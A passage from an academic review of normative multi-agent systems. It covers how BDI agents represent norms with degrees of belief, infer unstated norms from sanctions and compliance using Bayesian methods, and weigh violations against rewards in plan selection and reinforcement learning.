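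The formula is less convincing than the separation. Degrees of 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.97, but two conditions cannot be more likely to hold together than the less likely one alone. If one degree is 1 and the other is above 0, the result is 1. In the thesis's version of the marriage example, the agent is certain that it belongs to the Spanish institution but only half certain that it and b are a couple. Yet it becomes certain that the norm about couples is active and, after formalising the contract, that it is married. The article's multiplication would have given 0.5.

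An n-BDI agent learns about norms from messages that other agents, called experts, send it. Each expert reports a norm's salience, a number between 0 and 1. The agent averages the reports, giving more weight to experts with good reputations and less to those who disagree with experts of similar standing.

Criado Pacheco tested this with 100 agents and 100 norms. With 5 experts, the average error in salience was 17.4 per cent, compared with 18.1 for an ordinary reputation-weighted average and 22.9 for agents that trusted only the most reputable expert. With 50 experts, the errors were 6.2, 7.2 and 14.6 per cent. Most of the improvement came from consulting several experts, and treating outliers specially added little. Each simulated expert made its own random errors, so the benefit would probably be smaller if the experts copied one another.

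The meaning of salience is also unclear. The thesis defines it as how active and important a norm is within a group, but in the marriage example two lawyers use it to express how sure they are that a norm applies. A trivial norm that is certainly in force could therefore get the same salience value as an important one that may have been repealed.

### How a norm model goes wrong

The consequences of not knowing a norm depend on what kind of norm it is. An agent that doesn't know about a prohibition may be sanctioned, which at least reveals that something is wrong. An agent that doesn't know about a permission misses an opportunity and may never find out. Not knowing a constitutive norm can be the most harmful, because the agent performs institutional acts without meaning to. For example, a visitor who waves to a friend during an auction may unintentionally buy a painting. Degrees of belief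 don't reveal any of these gaps, because they measure doubt only about things the agent has represented.

Agents may take much longer to discover that a norm has been repealed than to discover a new one, because nobody punishes them for unnecessary obedience. A buyer that keeps to an abolished limit of five lots a day misses some profitable purchases, and every session without a penalty seems to confirm its model.

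In n-BDI, an expert reports a repeal by giving the norm a salience of 0. Suppose three experts with perfect reputations each gave a norm 0.6, and one then learns that the market has repealed it and reports 0. An ordinary average would fall to 0.40, but the thesis's method gives 0.47 because it treats the only expert with up-to-date information as an outlier. The rule that creates norm instances does not use salience, so as printed it could activate a norm that all the experts had reported as repealed. That norm would then have to be discounted at a later stage of reasoning.

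Misperceiving a fact usually does less harm, since the next observation may correct it. Criado Pacheco gives the example of roadworks signs left up after the work ended. An assistant that believes the signs slows its user down for a few kilometres. The harm is greater when other conclusions depend on the fact. For example, an employer's belief about what it owes depends on whether its employees have worked. The harm is also greater when the agent acts before it can look again, as when a buyer misreads the falling price in a Dutch auction and may have no chance to check it.

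If the agent misreads a constitutive norm, better observation will not correct the error. Suppose "in town" means the built-up area, but the agent takes it to mean the whole municipality. On a country road inside the municipal boundary, a perfect satellite fix makes it certain that the norm applies, so it drives at 50 unnecessarily. If it made the opposite mistake, it would speed and be fined. The misreading also makes the agent's desires wrong, because it uses the same misread norm to decide which physical acts will bring about what it wants. Criado and colleagues leave differing interpretations of constitutive norms to future work.

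### When to ask the institution

An agent that needs to know its current position should normally prefer the institution's answer to its own inference, because the institution acts on its own record. For example, a buyer can spend only the credit in the market's record, even if that record is mistaken.

The visibility experiment gives some support for this. The norm-ignoring agent's score rose linearly as more institutional facts became visible. If that score starts near zero, as it should for an agent that sees none of the facts and infers nothing, it would overtake the norm-realistic agent's score when slightly more than half the facts were visible. The observation-realistic agent did best over nearly the whole range, which suggests that an agent should ask where possible and infer the rest.

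But observations in the simulation used no time or resources. In a Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone bids, a buyer that stops to ask may lose the lot. Asking makes sense when the answer could arrive in time to change what the agent does. For example, a driver who will slow down at any certainty above 0.5 gains nothing from asking if the answer only raises that certainty from 0.8 to 1.

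An agent has more reason to ask about the rules than about passing facts, because one correct answer improves every later inference. Asking is especially useful for constitutive norms, because the agent's certainty does not indicate whether it has understood them. Some platforms keep their norms in a public repository. Consulting it would show an agent that a rule had been added or repealed, but would not settle what a term such as "in town" means.

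The agent still needs inference for acts it is only considering, unless the institution answers hypothetical questions. Inference also lets the agent check the record. If a buyer has paid but its governor reports that it still owes 1200, the buyer should keep both pieces of information so that it can notice the discrepancy and produce a receipt before the deadline.

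## How an agent works out norms that nobody has stated

An agent can ask about a rule only if it suspects that the rule exists. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, by Savarimuthu and colleagues, describes an imaginary auction house where a buyer who has won three lots of the same kind in a row may not bid for a fourth, so that other buyers have a chance. A newcomer who knows how to bid could still break this rule without realising it exists. Norm identification is the problem of inferring which norms exist from observed behaviour, sanctions and messages.

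The newcomer may not be able to rely on the other buyers to tell it the norms. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, lists several reasons: the communication channel may have little bandwidth, the norm may be implicit, the newcomer may not share the members' vocabulary, somebody may lie, and the norms may change later. The newcomer then has to work out which norms exist and whom they bind from what others do, whom they punish and what they say in passing.

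### Why regular behaviour is not enough

Suppose the newcomer watches five buyers each win three lots of hake in a row and then sit out the fourth. The three-lot rule would explain this, but perhaps nobody can sell more than three lots in a day. A regularity alone doesn't establish a norm, since buyers may all wear boots without being required to.

EMIL-A, the agent developed in the EMIL project, runs some risk of mistaking habits for norms. It collects commands, evaluations ("that was greedy"), assertions and observed conduct, and treats a behaviour as a potential norm once the evidence passes a threshold. According to Cranefield and colleagues, a behaviour can qualify simply because it is more common than the alternative in the same context. Remarks are much better evidence than frequency, since people don't say "you mustn't bid again" about a habit. But the agent has to recognise which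 remarks are normative, so its designer must build in some understanding of norms.

Savarimuthu and colleagues use sanctions to distinguish norms from conventions. For them, a convention is something most people expect of one another, such as driving on the left in ancient Rome, whereas people punish violations of a norm. Under the definition used here, a norm can exist without anyone enforcing it, so a sanction is better treated as evidence of a norm than as part of the definition.

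### Working back from sanctions

The main example is set in a public park. An observer sees agent A eat and drop litter, agent B walk past, A walk on, and B shout at A. The observer recognises shouting as a sanction but does not know what A did wrong. It therefore collects the events that came before each sanction it has seen, and treats any event or sequence of events that recurs often enough as a candidate norm.

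Several innocent acts may pass this test. Walking, for example, precedes nearly everything people do in parks. The observer then asks a nearby agent whether a particular candidate is a norm. Savarimuthu and colleagues have the observer infer candidates before asking because a general question could bring back a long list of mostly irrelevant norms, and because an agent with its own candidates is harder to mislead. They admit that the other agent can still lie about a specific candidate.

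Obligations are harder to infer from sanctions than prohibitions are, because the sanction follows an omission. If a waiter shouts at a diner who ordered, ate, paid and left, none of those actions is the offence. The observer has to compare the episode with others that ended without a sanction and notice that those diners also left a tip.

A more basic limit is that the method can learn only from violations. In a market where every buyer respects the three-lot rule, nobody rebukes anyone and the newcomer learns nothing. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2013) describes a method that learns from compliance instead. The observer works out other agents' goals and the plans that would achieve them, then looks for states that the agents always avoid or always pass through. If a courier repeatedly walks round a square when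 the direct path crosses it, a norm probably forbids crossing it. In its simplest form, this method assumes that everyone complies. Oren and Meneguzzi also describe a version that tolerates violations, but Cranefield and colleagues consider it too memory-intensive for any domain of reasonable size.

### Weighing both kinds of evidence

Cranefield and colleagues, who include Savarimuthu, Oren and Meneguzzi, combine the two approaches using Bayes' theorem. For each candidate norm, the agent keeps the odds that the norm exists against the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. Each observation changes the odds as follows:

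new odds = old odds × p(observation | norm) / p(observation | no norms)

The probabilities come from a simple model of how agents choose. An agent lists the plans that would achieve its goal. With some probability it decides to comply with the norm, and it then picks at random among the plans that respect it. Otherwise it picks at random from the whole list.

In the auction, a buyer that has won three lots can either bid for the fourth or sit it out. Suppose 80 per cent of buyers comply with norms, and a buyer that isn't following the three-lot rule is equally likely to do either. If the rule exists, the chance that a buyer sits out is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.5. Each buyer that sits out therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

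Let the newcomer start with a probability of 0.1 that the rule exists, which is odds of 1 to 9. After five buyers have sat out, the odds are

1/9 × 1.8⁵ ≈ 2.1

which corresponds to a probability of 2.1 / 3.1, or about 0.68.

| Buyers seen sitting out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rule | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The result depends heavily on what buyers would do without the rule. If nine in ten would stop after three lots anyway, the chance of sitting out is 0.98 with the rule and 0.9 without it. The same five observations then raise the probability that the rule exists only to about 0.15. Likewise, the boots are no evidence of a norm, because people in a wet fish hall would wear them anyway.

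### What one sanction adds

A sixth buyer then wins three lots and bids for a fourth. The bid is evidence against the rule, though what happens after it matters more. The probability of such a bid is 0.1 if the rule exists and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the probability that the rule exists falls from 0.68 to 0.30.

Cranefield and colleagues describe sanctioning with three numbers. People notice a violation with probability p_obs and, having noticed it, sanction it with probability p_sanc. They also punish one another for private reasons with probability p_pun, whether or not there is a norm. After a violation, the chance of seeing a sanction is

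p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc

If there are no norms, the chance is p_pun. The table shows the newcomer's belief after the sixth buyer's bid, first with the values from the experiments and then with less reliable enforcement.

| Enforcement | p_pun | p_obs × p_sanc | Probability if someone rebukes the buyer | Probability if nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
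| Occasional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Occasional, with many private quarrels | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

With the experimental values, a single sanction multiplies the odds by about 98, far more than all five compliant buyers together, while an unpunished violation almost rules the norm out. Where enforcement is patchy, the newcomer learns little when a violation goes unpunished, and where people often shout at each other for other reasons, even a rebuke is weak evidence.

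A newcomer to a market needs to know how the market enforces its norms before it can learn what they are. Cranefield and colleagues fix the numbers describing enforcement in advance. An agent that wrongly assumed strict enforcement would reject a real norm after seeing a single violation go unpunished, which seems to me the easiest way for the method to fail in practice.

### How well the combined method worked

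The test world was a random graph of 35 nodes. Agents moved from node to node to reach their goals, and seven norms governed their movement. A norm could forbid a node or require agents to pass through it, either always or only after they had visited some other node. The observer ranked all possible norms by their odds and obeyed those at the top of the list.

Cranefield and colleagues scored the observer's behaviour because differently worded norms can overlap. Precision is the percentage of the observer's plans that complied with the real norms. Recall is the percentage of compliant plans that the observer was willing to use, so an agent that obeys norms that don't exist has low recall. The table gives both after 20 observations, averaged over 50 runs.

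| Chance that an agent disregards the norms | Bayesian method | Mining events before sanctions | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The Bayesian method clearly performed best, but about a third of its plans still broke a real norm. With 1 per cent disregard, precision was 63 after a single observation and barely changed after that, while recall rose from 43 to 96. In that setting, the observer mostly learned what it was allowed to do and got little better at avoiding violations.

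The comparison also favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated agents chose their plans by the same model that the Bayesian observer used to interpret them, and the norms came from its own language. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put the other methods at a disadvantage. They attribute the older methods' poor results to inferring many more norms. Plan recognition did infer more, 25 to 30 against 18 for the Bayesian method, but sanction mining always inferred fewer than 18, so its norms must have been the wrong ones.

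Ranking all possible norms works only if the agent can list them. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) instead uses a grammar that can generate norms of many forms, and a random search that favours those that explain the observations. The paper reports that this identified norms effectively in a simulated robot-arm task.

### Learning from what others give up

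*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses no sanctions. Its agents collect apples in a simulated landscape. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty, so somebody has to clean it. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

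Three experienced agents follow five norms. For example, no agent may take apples from another's territory, cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent polluted, and farmers must pay cleaners in apples. A newcomer watches for 300 steps and assigns a probability to each of 68 candidate norms. It assumes that everyone else already knows the norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests.

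Under this assumption, an agent that acts against its own interest provides evidence of a norm. The newcomer estimates each action's value to the other agent, and expects that agent to choose an action with probability proportional to e raised to that value. Suppose a passer-by can take an apple, which is worth 1, or walk on, which is worth 0. Without a norm, it walks on with probability 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27. If a norm lowers the value of taking the apple by 3, to −2, the probability of walking on is about 0.88. Seeing one agent walk past the apple therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 3.3. If the apple were worth nothing to the passer-by, the factor would be only about 1.9, so restraint is stronger evidence of a norm when the temptation is greater.

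The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps agents need to learn norms by trial and error. But their newcomer started with considerable advantages, including a list of candidate norms that contained the correct ones, a reasonably accurate model of its surroundings and a clear view of what everyone did.

The newcomer also learned many norms that did not exist. Between steps 75 and 300, recall (the share of real norms that it accepted) rose from 0.25 to 0.83, but precision (the share of accepted norms that were real) fell from 0.47 to 0.32. These figures are not comparable with those for the graph, because the measures are defined differently. On average, the newcomer finished with about four real norms and nine false ones.

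Some of the false norms were harmless. An agent that must clean the river at 30 per cent pollution must also clean it at 40 per cent, so accepting the second rule adds nothing to its duties. The newcomer accepted both because it updated each norm separately, as if no other norm could explain the same behaviour. A method that considered sets of norms together could attribute the behaviour to one norm and find no support for its near-duplicates, but 68 norms can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets.

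The newcomer inferred other false norms about situations it had never observed. It concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted. The cleaners always kept pollution below that level, so the newcomer never saw how anyone behaved above it. An agent with this belief would not move when the river was badly polluted and somebody needed to walk there to clean it.

The newcomer also failed to learn that farmers were obliged to pay their cleaners. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often did not manage it, and the newcomer could not distinguish an agent that failed to pay from one that owed nothing. After 300 steps, it gave the obligation a probability of only about 0.4. Because the agents did not talk, it never heard a remark such as "sorry, I'll bring it tomorrow", which would have shown that the farmer owed payment.

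How far people learn norms this way is less clear. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) notes that there was little research on how people infer social norms, apart from a few simulation studies.

### Whom the norm binds

A newcomer that sees one agent clean the river has to decide whether cleaning is the duty of that agent, all cleaners or everyone. To handle this, Frantz and colleagues have agents generalise from the conduct of individuals to those individuals' social roles. The problem was easier in the apple world, because each agent's appearance showed its role and the candidate norms already mentioned roles.

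Even so, duties that belonged to a role were hard to pass on. In a second experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used a group of six agents, two in each role. Each agent died after a fixed lifespan, and its successor started with almost no belief in any norm. Three of the original six knew the norms. The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a new agent could learn it from all five of the others. A new cleaner, for example, could learn its duties only from the other cleaner, and the group eventually forgot all its obligations, even with lifespans of 600 steps.

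Besides rarity, the way these agents chose norms probably contributed. Every ten steps they chose again which of their uncertain norms to follow, so a cleaner could set off for the river and abandon the job halfway. Anyone watching then had less reason to believe the duty existed. An institution could reduce the problem by giving each new cleaner more than one colleague to watch, or by writing the duty down.

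### Norms with the same effects, and norms with exceptions

Sometimes an agent cannot identify a norm however much behaviour it observes. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can get from a to d through either b or c. With only these two routes, a rule against going from a to b has the same effect as a rule that requires going from a to c, so an observer can safely follow either. If a third route opens through e, the prohibition allows it but the obligation doesn't, and the observer cannot tell from its earlier observations which rule applies.

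Exceptions cause a similar difficulty. If nobody rebukes a buyer who bids for a fourth lot, perhaps there is no rule, perhaps nobody noticed, or perhaps the rule lapses when there are no other bidders. The calculation above covers only the first two possibilities. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis that also reviews norm-mining techniques, addresses the third. It presents an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons that make a norm inapplicable and the further reasons that make it apply again. Alcaraz evaluated the algorithm on existing datasets, which is easier than working in a market where the agent sees only a few cases and must act between them.

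### When the norms change

An agent can keep believing in a norm after it has been dropped, because the earlier evidence still counts. Suppose the newcomer has watched 20 buyers sit out their fourth lot, which puts the odds of the three-lot rule at about 14,000 to 1. The auction house then drops the rule, and half the buyers start to bid. If the newcomer considers only what buyers do, it needs about 19 more observations before it thinks the rule is more likely to be gone than not. If it had first watched 200 compliant buyers, it would need well over 200 more. If enforcement is strict and the newcomer also pays attention to sanctions, two unpunished bids are enough to overturn the belief it formed from the first 20 buyers.

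Savarimuthu and colleagues give their agent a limited memory and have it re-examine its norms at regular intervals. If it finds no recent sanctions for breaking a norm, it deletes that norm. They recognise that this can be a mistake, since sanctions also disappear when everyone has accepted the norm and nobody breaks it. An agent that wrongly deletes a norm against littering in a park then litters, is reprimanded and learns the norm again, which may be tolerable. For a rule with a serious penalty, it would be better to combine the limited memory with evidence from compliance, so that the agent does not delete a norm that everyone obeys.

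### Norms that exist because everyone infers them

The calculation for the three-lot rule treated the five buyers as independent. Suppose the first buyer sat out because it had enough hake, and the other four were newcomers who copied it. Those four would have sat out whether or not the rule existed, so they add no evidence, and the right probability is 0.17 instead of 0.68. An observer at the back of the hall can't tell the two cases apart. Another newcomer who calculates 0.68 may well sit out too, which would make the next one even more confident that the rule exists.

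Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents can make this error because they are designed to assume that the others know the norms for certain. In a third experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put together three agents that started with no norms. The agents tried out possible norms, saw one another apparently complying, and came to share a set of norms without any punishment. Many of these norms served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that this happened because the agents were built to be reluctant to break a norm they believed in, and expect agents that chose their norms more strategically to settle on more useful ones.

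Whether such agents are mistaken depends on the kind of norm. If the newcomers think the auction house has issued the three-lot rule, they are wrong and will stay wrong until somebody asks the management. But an s-norm consists of mutual expectations, so once all the buyers expect one another to sit out, the norm exists, even though the belief in it began as an error.

Pointless norms can be useful. Köster and colleagues trained agents by trial and error to forage for berries, some of which were poisonous with a delayed effect. The agents did better when the group punished eating the poisonous berries, and better still when it also punished eating a harmless kind, because the extra rule gave them more practice at enforcement. Vinitsky and colleagues also used punishment to teach agents norms, training each agent to predict what the group would publicly punish. Such an agent has no reason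 to distinguish useful norms from pointless ones, since it predicts only whether others will object.

An agent that is unsure whether a norm exists could test it by breaking it once and watching the reaction. The risk is small for the fourth lot of hake, where the worst outcome is probably a rebuke, but testing a rule about poison or payment this way would be reckless. The test also works badly when enforcement is patchy. If people punish only one violation in ten, the agent would have to break the rule 21 times without any reaction before its confidence that the rule exists fell from 0.9 to below one half.

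## How an agent's model of the norms affects what it does

A buyer that knows it owes money for a lot still has to fit the payment into its plans, and it may decide not to pay. A norm can affect such decisions at several points.

| Point in the decision | Effect on a buyer at the fish auction |
|---|---|
| Goals | After winning a lot, it adopts the goal of paying |
| Plans | It drops any plan that involves leaving before it has paid |
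| Details of a plan | It bids only for lots within its credit limit |
| Value of outcomes | It counts a likely fine as a cost of breaking a rule |

If an agent discards a plan because it breaks a norm, it never compares that plan with the alternatives, so it can't tell when complying means giving up a lot. If it instead considers only the fines for breaking norms, it rules out no plans, even those its owner would find unacceptable.

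Most designs combine several of these. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* gives the example of an agent that can use public transport, where passengers without a valid ticket risk a fine. The agent should be able to add buying a ticket to its plan, or to travel without one after considering the fine. It should also consider the ticket and the fine when choosing how to travel. If it considered the ticket only after choosing the bus, it might miss a cheaper way to get there.

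In Kollingbaum and Norman's NoA (2003), an early system, the agent chooses from ready-made plans. Alcaraz explains that NoA labels actions as forbidden but leaves them available. The agent violates a norm only when it cannot comply with them all. NoA does not represent punishments, so the agent treats a norm that carries a ten-euro fine the same as one that could get it expelled from the market.

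A later system by Meneguzzi and Luck removes plans that would violate a prohibition and adds plans for meeting obligations. Its norms can refer only to one exact version of a plan or to all versions, so to keep evacuees out of unsafe areas, a designer would have to write a separate norm for each version or ban evacuation altogether.

### Norms on the details of a plan

Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012), in *Nu-BDI*, introduced a more precise method, and Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, describe it in full. The architecture is called ν-BDI and is different from the n-BDI architecture described earlier. An obligation in ν-BDI has the form

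⟨O φ ∘ Γ, activation, expiry, name⟩

and a prohibition has F in place of O. Here φ is an action or a state of affairs, and Γ limits the values that can fill its blanks. An agent fulfils an obligation by acting on at least one set of values within the limits, whereas a prohibition covers all of them. A single norm can therefore ban movement into any area numbered from 100 to 500.

In ν-BDI, when the activation condition becomes true, the agent creates a specific norm with the current values filled in. This norm lasts until the expiry condition becomes true. An obligation that expires unfulfilled counts as violated and is then removed, so the agent no longer owes a debt after its deadline.

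To choose a plan, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It updates its beliefs and then its specific norms.
2. It lists the plans that suit the latest event, with every way of filling in their blanks.
3. It simulates each option one action at a time, updating its beliefs and norms after each action.
4. It counts the norms that each option would fulfil and violate.
5. It adopts the option with the highest utility.

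The utility of an option is

base utility + (fulfilments × f_w) − (violations × v_w)

where the base utility is the value of achieving the goal, and f_w and v_w are weights that the designer sets. The simulation assumes that every action succeeds.

### The flood example

A program helps an emergency team respond to a flood in area 1, which contains high-risk buildings. Areas 2 to 5 are low-risk. The plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to area Y, and deploy emergency services from area Z, where Z must be a higher number than Y. Two norms apply:

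F evacuate(X, Y), active when Y becomes unsafe, until Y is safe

O deploy(Z, X) ∘ {X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3}, active when X is high-risk and clear of people, until X is secured

Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which activates a ban on evacuating anyone to area 2. Evacuating area 1 then leaves it clear, which activates a duty to deploy emergency services from area 2, 3 or 4. Neither norm is in force when the agent starts to plan, so the agent discovers them only by simulating the plan step by step. If it checked only the current norms, it would find no conflict with any version of the plan.

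There are six ways to fill in the blanks. The scores below use a base utility of 0 and weights of 1.

| Evacuate to | Deploy from | Ban on evacuation | Duty to deploy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

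The agent therefore keeps its plan and avoids only the details that would break a norm, so it evacuates people to area 3 and deploys emergency services from area 4.

An agent that reasons correctly about norms can still choose badly if its plans leave out the best option. This happens in Meneguzzi and colleagues' example, though they do not mention it. The agent deploys from area 4, but the only emergency worker in its beliefs, Lee, is in area 3, so nobody is sent. The duty still counts as fulfilled because the plan only has to contain a suitable deployment action. Evacuating people to area 4 and sending Lee from area 3 would satisfy both norms and get him to the flood, but the plan rules this out by requiring Z, the area workers deploy from, to be higher than Y, the area people are evacuated to.

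When fulfilment is rewarded (f_w above zero), an agent can also gain by bringing norms into force and then obeying them. For example, the ban on evacuating to area 2 exists only because the agent isolated area 1, and the agent then gets a point for respecting it. An otherwise identical plan without the isolation step would score 1 instead of 2.

### When every plan breaks a norm

Suppose area 4 is also high-risk, so the plan cannot use it. Each of the three remaining options violates at least one norm. Evacuating people to area 2 and deploying from area 3 scores 0, as does evacuating to area 3 and deploying from area 5. Evacuating to area 2 and deploying from area 5 scores −2.

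ν-BDI is meant to violate as few norms as possible in such cases. With equal base utilities and f_w set to 0, the highest score does go to the option with the fewest violations. With f_w at 1, however, an option that fulfils three norms and violates one scores 2, which beats an option that fulfils one and violates none.

Even the stricter setting leaves a tie between sending people into an unsafe area and sending help from too far away, because the formula weights all violations equally. Most people would probably think the first is much worse. The agent language N-2APL could break the tie, since it ranks goals and norms by importance. In *Programming norm-aware agents* (2012), Alechina, Dastani and Logan show that its agents commit to plans that achieve their most important goals and obligations on time while respecting their most important prohibitions.

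Evidence that ν-BDI works in practice is thin. Meneguzzi and colleagues say they tested it on an evacuation scenario and the computation required stayed within reasonable bounds, but they report no running times and leave a detailed analysis of the added computation to future work. They criticise NoA for its lack of testing and evaluation, but their own evaluation is only slightly better. Running times would be useful because the agent simulates every option, and the number of options would grow from 6 with 4 low-risk areas to 4,950 with 100.

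### The normative system as an agent

ν-BDI counts a violation whether or not anyone would punish it. An agent that cares about punishment has to predict how the institution will respond. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre propose that the agent should treat the normative system as if it were another agent with beliefs and goals. The agent can then predict the system's response in the same way that a bidder predicts a rival's next bid.

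In this model, constitutive norms are the normative system's beliefs. A fact p counts as q in context C if and only if the system believes that q follows from p and C together. Regulative norms are the system's goals. If it has the goal that nobody enters a certain field, it also has the goals of treating entry as a violation and punishing it.

Suppose a walker wants to cross a fenced field. The walker reasons as follows:

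1. The system believes that a fenced field is somebody's property.
2. It has the goal that nobody trespasses on property.
3. It will therefore treat crossing the field as a violation.
4. It also has the goal of punishing violations, so a penalty will probably follow.

The walker can then compare the penalty with the time saved by crossing.

A designer could leave out property and forbid people to enter fenced fields. The walker's prediction would be the same. But if the law later recognises another form of property, this design needs a new prohibition or a change to the old one, whereas a design that includes property needs only a new constitutive norm.

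The designs can also differ in what follows from an exception. If people may enter fenced fields beside a river, the law can either permit entry to this kind of property or declare that such fields are not property. A walker may cross in either case, but somebody who wants to buy a riverside field needs to know which rule applies, because under the second there may be no owner to buy it from.

An earlier version of the model implied that every fact counts as itself, so a fence would count as a fence in law. Boella and van der Torre remove this implication by using a logic without the rule p → p, which keeps brute facts, such as fences, separate from legal categories, such as property.

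The system's "beliefs" and "goals" are a modelling device. Norms have to be public, unlike people's beliefs, which are usually private, and Boella and van der Torre stress that the imagined agent exists only because the participants collectively accept it. The device is convenient for programmers because an agent that can already model its rivals needs few additions to model the system too. But it represents the institution as a single, consistent mind. At Blanes, where the staff sometimes depart from the rules, an agent trying to predict a punishment also needs a model of the staff.

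### A choice with numbers

Suppose a buyer has won three lots of hake and could make 40 euros by buying a fourth. The three-lot rule forbids this, and the fine is 300 euros. The staff count loosely, so they might not notice. If p is the chance of detection, the expected result of breaking the rule is

40 − p × 300

If the buyer believes p is 0.1, it expects to gain 10 euros, so it bids. If it believes p is 0.2, it expects to lose 20 euros, so it does not bid. The choice changes at p = 40/300, or about 0.13. In ν-BDI's formula, the base utility is 40, and the violation weight is 30 for p = 0.1 and 60 for p = 0.2.

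Errors elsewhere in the norm model can also reverse the choice. If the buyer is unsure whether the rule exists, it should multiply the expected fine by the probability it assigns to the rule existing. The table includes two of the probabilities the newcomer reached in the previous section, after watching four and then five buyers sit out.

| What the buyer believes | Expected result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
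| The rule exists, detection 0.1 | +10 | Bid |
| The rule exists, detection 0.2 | −20 | Sit out |
| The rule exists, detection 0.1, fine 500 | −10 | Sit out |
| 0.54 chance that the rule exists, detection 0.2 | +7.6 | Bid |
| 0.68 chance that the rule exists, detection 0.2 | −0.8 | Sit out |

If the true chance of detection is 0.2 but the buyer believes it is 0.1, it expects to gain 1,000 euros from a hundred violations but loses 2,000 on average. The buyer will be slow to learn the true rate from experience, because ten violations bring an average of two fines instead of the one it expects, and even at a detection rate of 0.1 it would get two or more about a quarter of the time.

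The opposite error, believing that p is 0.2 when it is 0.1, can persist like belief in a repealed norm, because the buyer always sits out. By this calculation, the error costs the buyer 10 euros each time, although the market's operator would presumably welcome it.

### Should agents weigh violations at all?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether agents should be able to violate norms deliberately. Alcaraz contrasts Castelfranchi and colleagues, whose agents can do so in some contexts, with Boman, who kept agents compliant by methods such as removing harmful actions from their options.

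Emergencies are the strongest reason to allow the choice, as with the nurse who shared a patient's data. In an example from Meneguzzi and colleagues, autonomous vehicles in a disaster area may have to break altitude or right-of-way rules to rescue a critically ill survivor.

Alcaraz argues against subtracting a penalty for each violation from an agent's reward. If the reward has no upper limit, some reward will always be large enough to justify a violation. He compares this to Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. Cancelling the reward after a violation does not work either. An action with a reward of -10 would then have a reward of 0 if it also broke a rule, and two violations would be no worse than one.

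In his alternative, the agent finds the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of these. No reward can then justify a violation, but the agent would give up any benefit to avoid a tiny chance of a trivial violation. For this reason, Alcaraz offers a version with a tolerance margin. Suppose action a has no expected violations and a reward of 10, while action c has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. The strict rule selects a, while a margin of 0.3 allows c.

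The rescue vehicle would still need an exception to the right-of-way rule or a generous margin, and someone would have to specify either one in advance. When every action breaks some norm, even a strict agent needs a way to decide which violation is worse. Alcaraz suggests ranking or weighting the norms.

Another objection is that fines explain poorly why people comply. If p is 0 in the calculation above, the buyer breaks the rule to gain one cent, but many people keep rules when nobody is watching. They may think the rule is fair or have promised to keep it. Boella and van der Torre follow Castelfranchi in holding that norms serve interests, such as avoiding accidents. The three-lot rule gives other buyers a chance, and a norm model that contains only the fine omits this purpose. Under such a model, a fourth bid in an empty hall is as bad as one that shuts out ten other buyers.

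Some designs give agents other reasons to comply. Alcaraz reports that Cardoso and Oliveira give agents a degree of social awareness, which can lead them to meet obligations that don't benefit them. In the auction, a buyer that valued compliance itself at more than 10 euros would sit out even with a 0.1 chance of detection. This approach still assigns compliance a monetary value, which people who keep a promise rarely do. In the design by Joseph and colleagues, agents adopt the norms that best fit their existing beliefs, desires and intentions, without using expected utility.

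The simple calculation is still useful to an institution, which cannot see why its participants comply and has to allow for some who care only about fines. If the chance of detection is 0.1, a fine above 400 euros would deter such buyers from a violation that gains them 40 euros. The calculation is much less suitable as the whole of an agent's reasoning about norms, because the agent's good behaviour would then depend on how well others watch it.

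### Learning to comply

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using numerical rewards. Neufeld's norm-guided agent, which Alcaraz builds on, learns two estimates for each action a in each situation s. Q_R(s, a) is the total reward it can expect, and Q_V(s, a) is the total number of violations, counted as negative. After each action, the agent updates both estimates by the same rule:

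Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

For Q_R, r is the reward just received, and for Q_V, r is −1 for each violation. The new situation is s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α determines how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ determines the weight given to later results.

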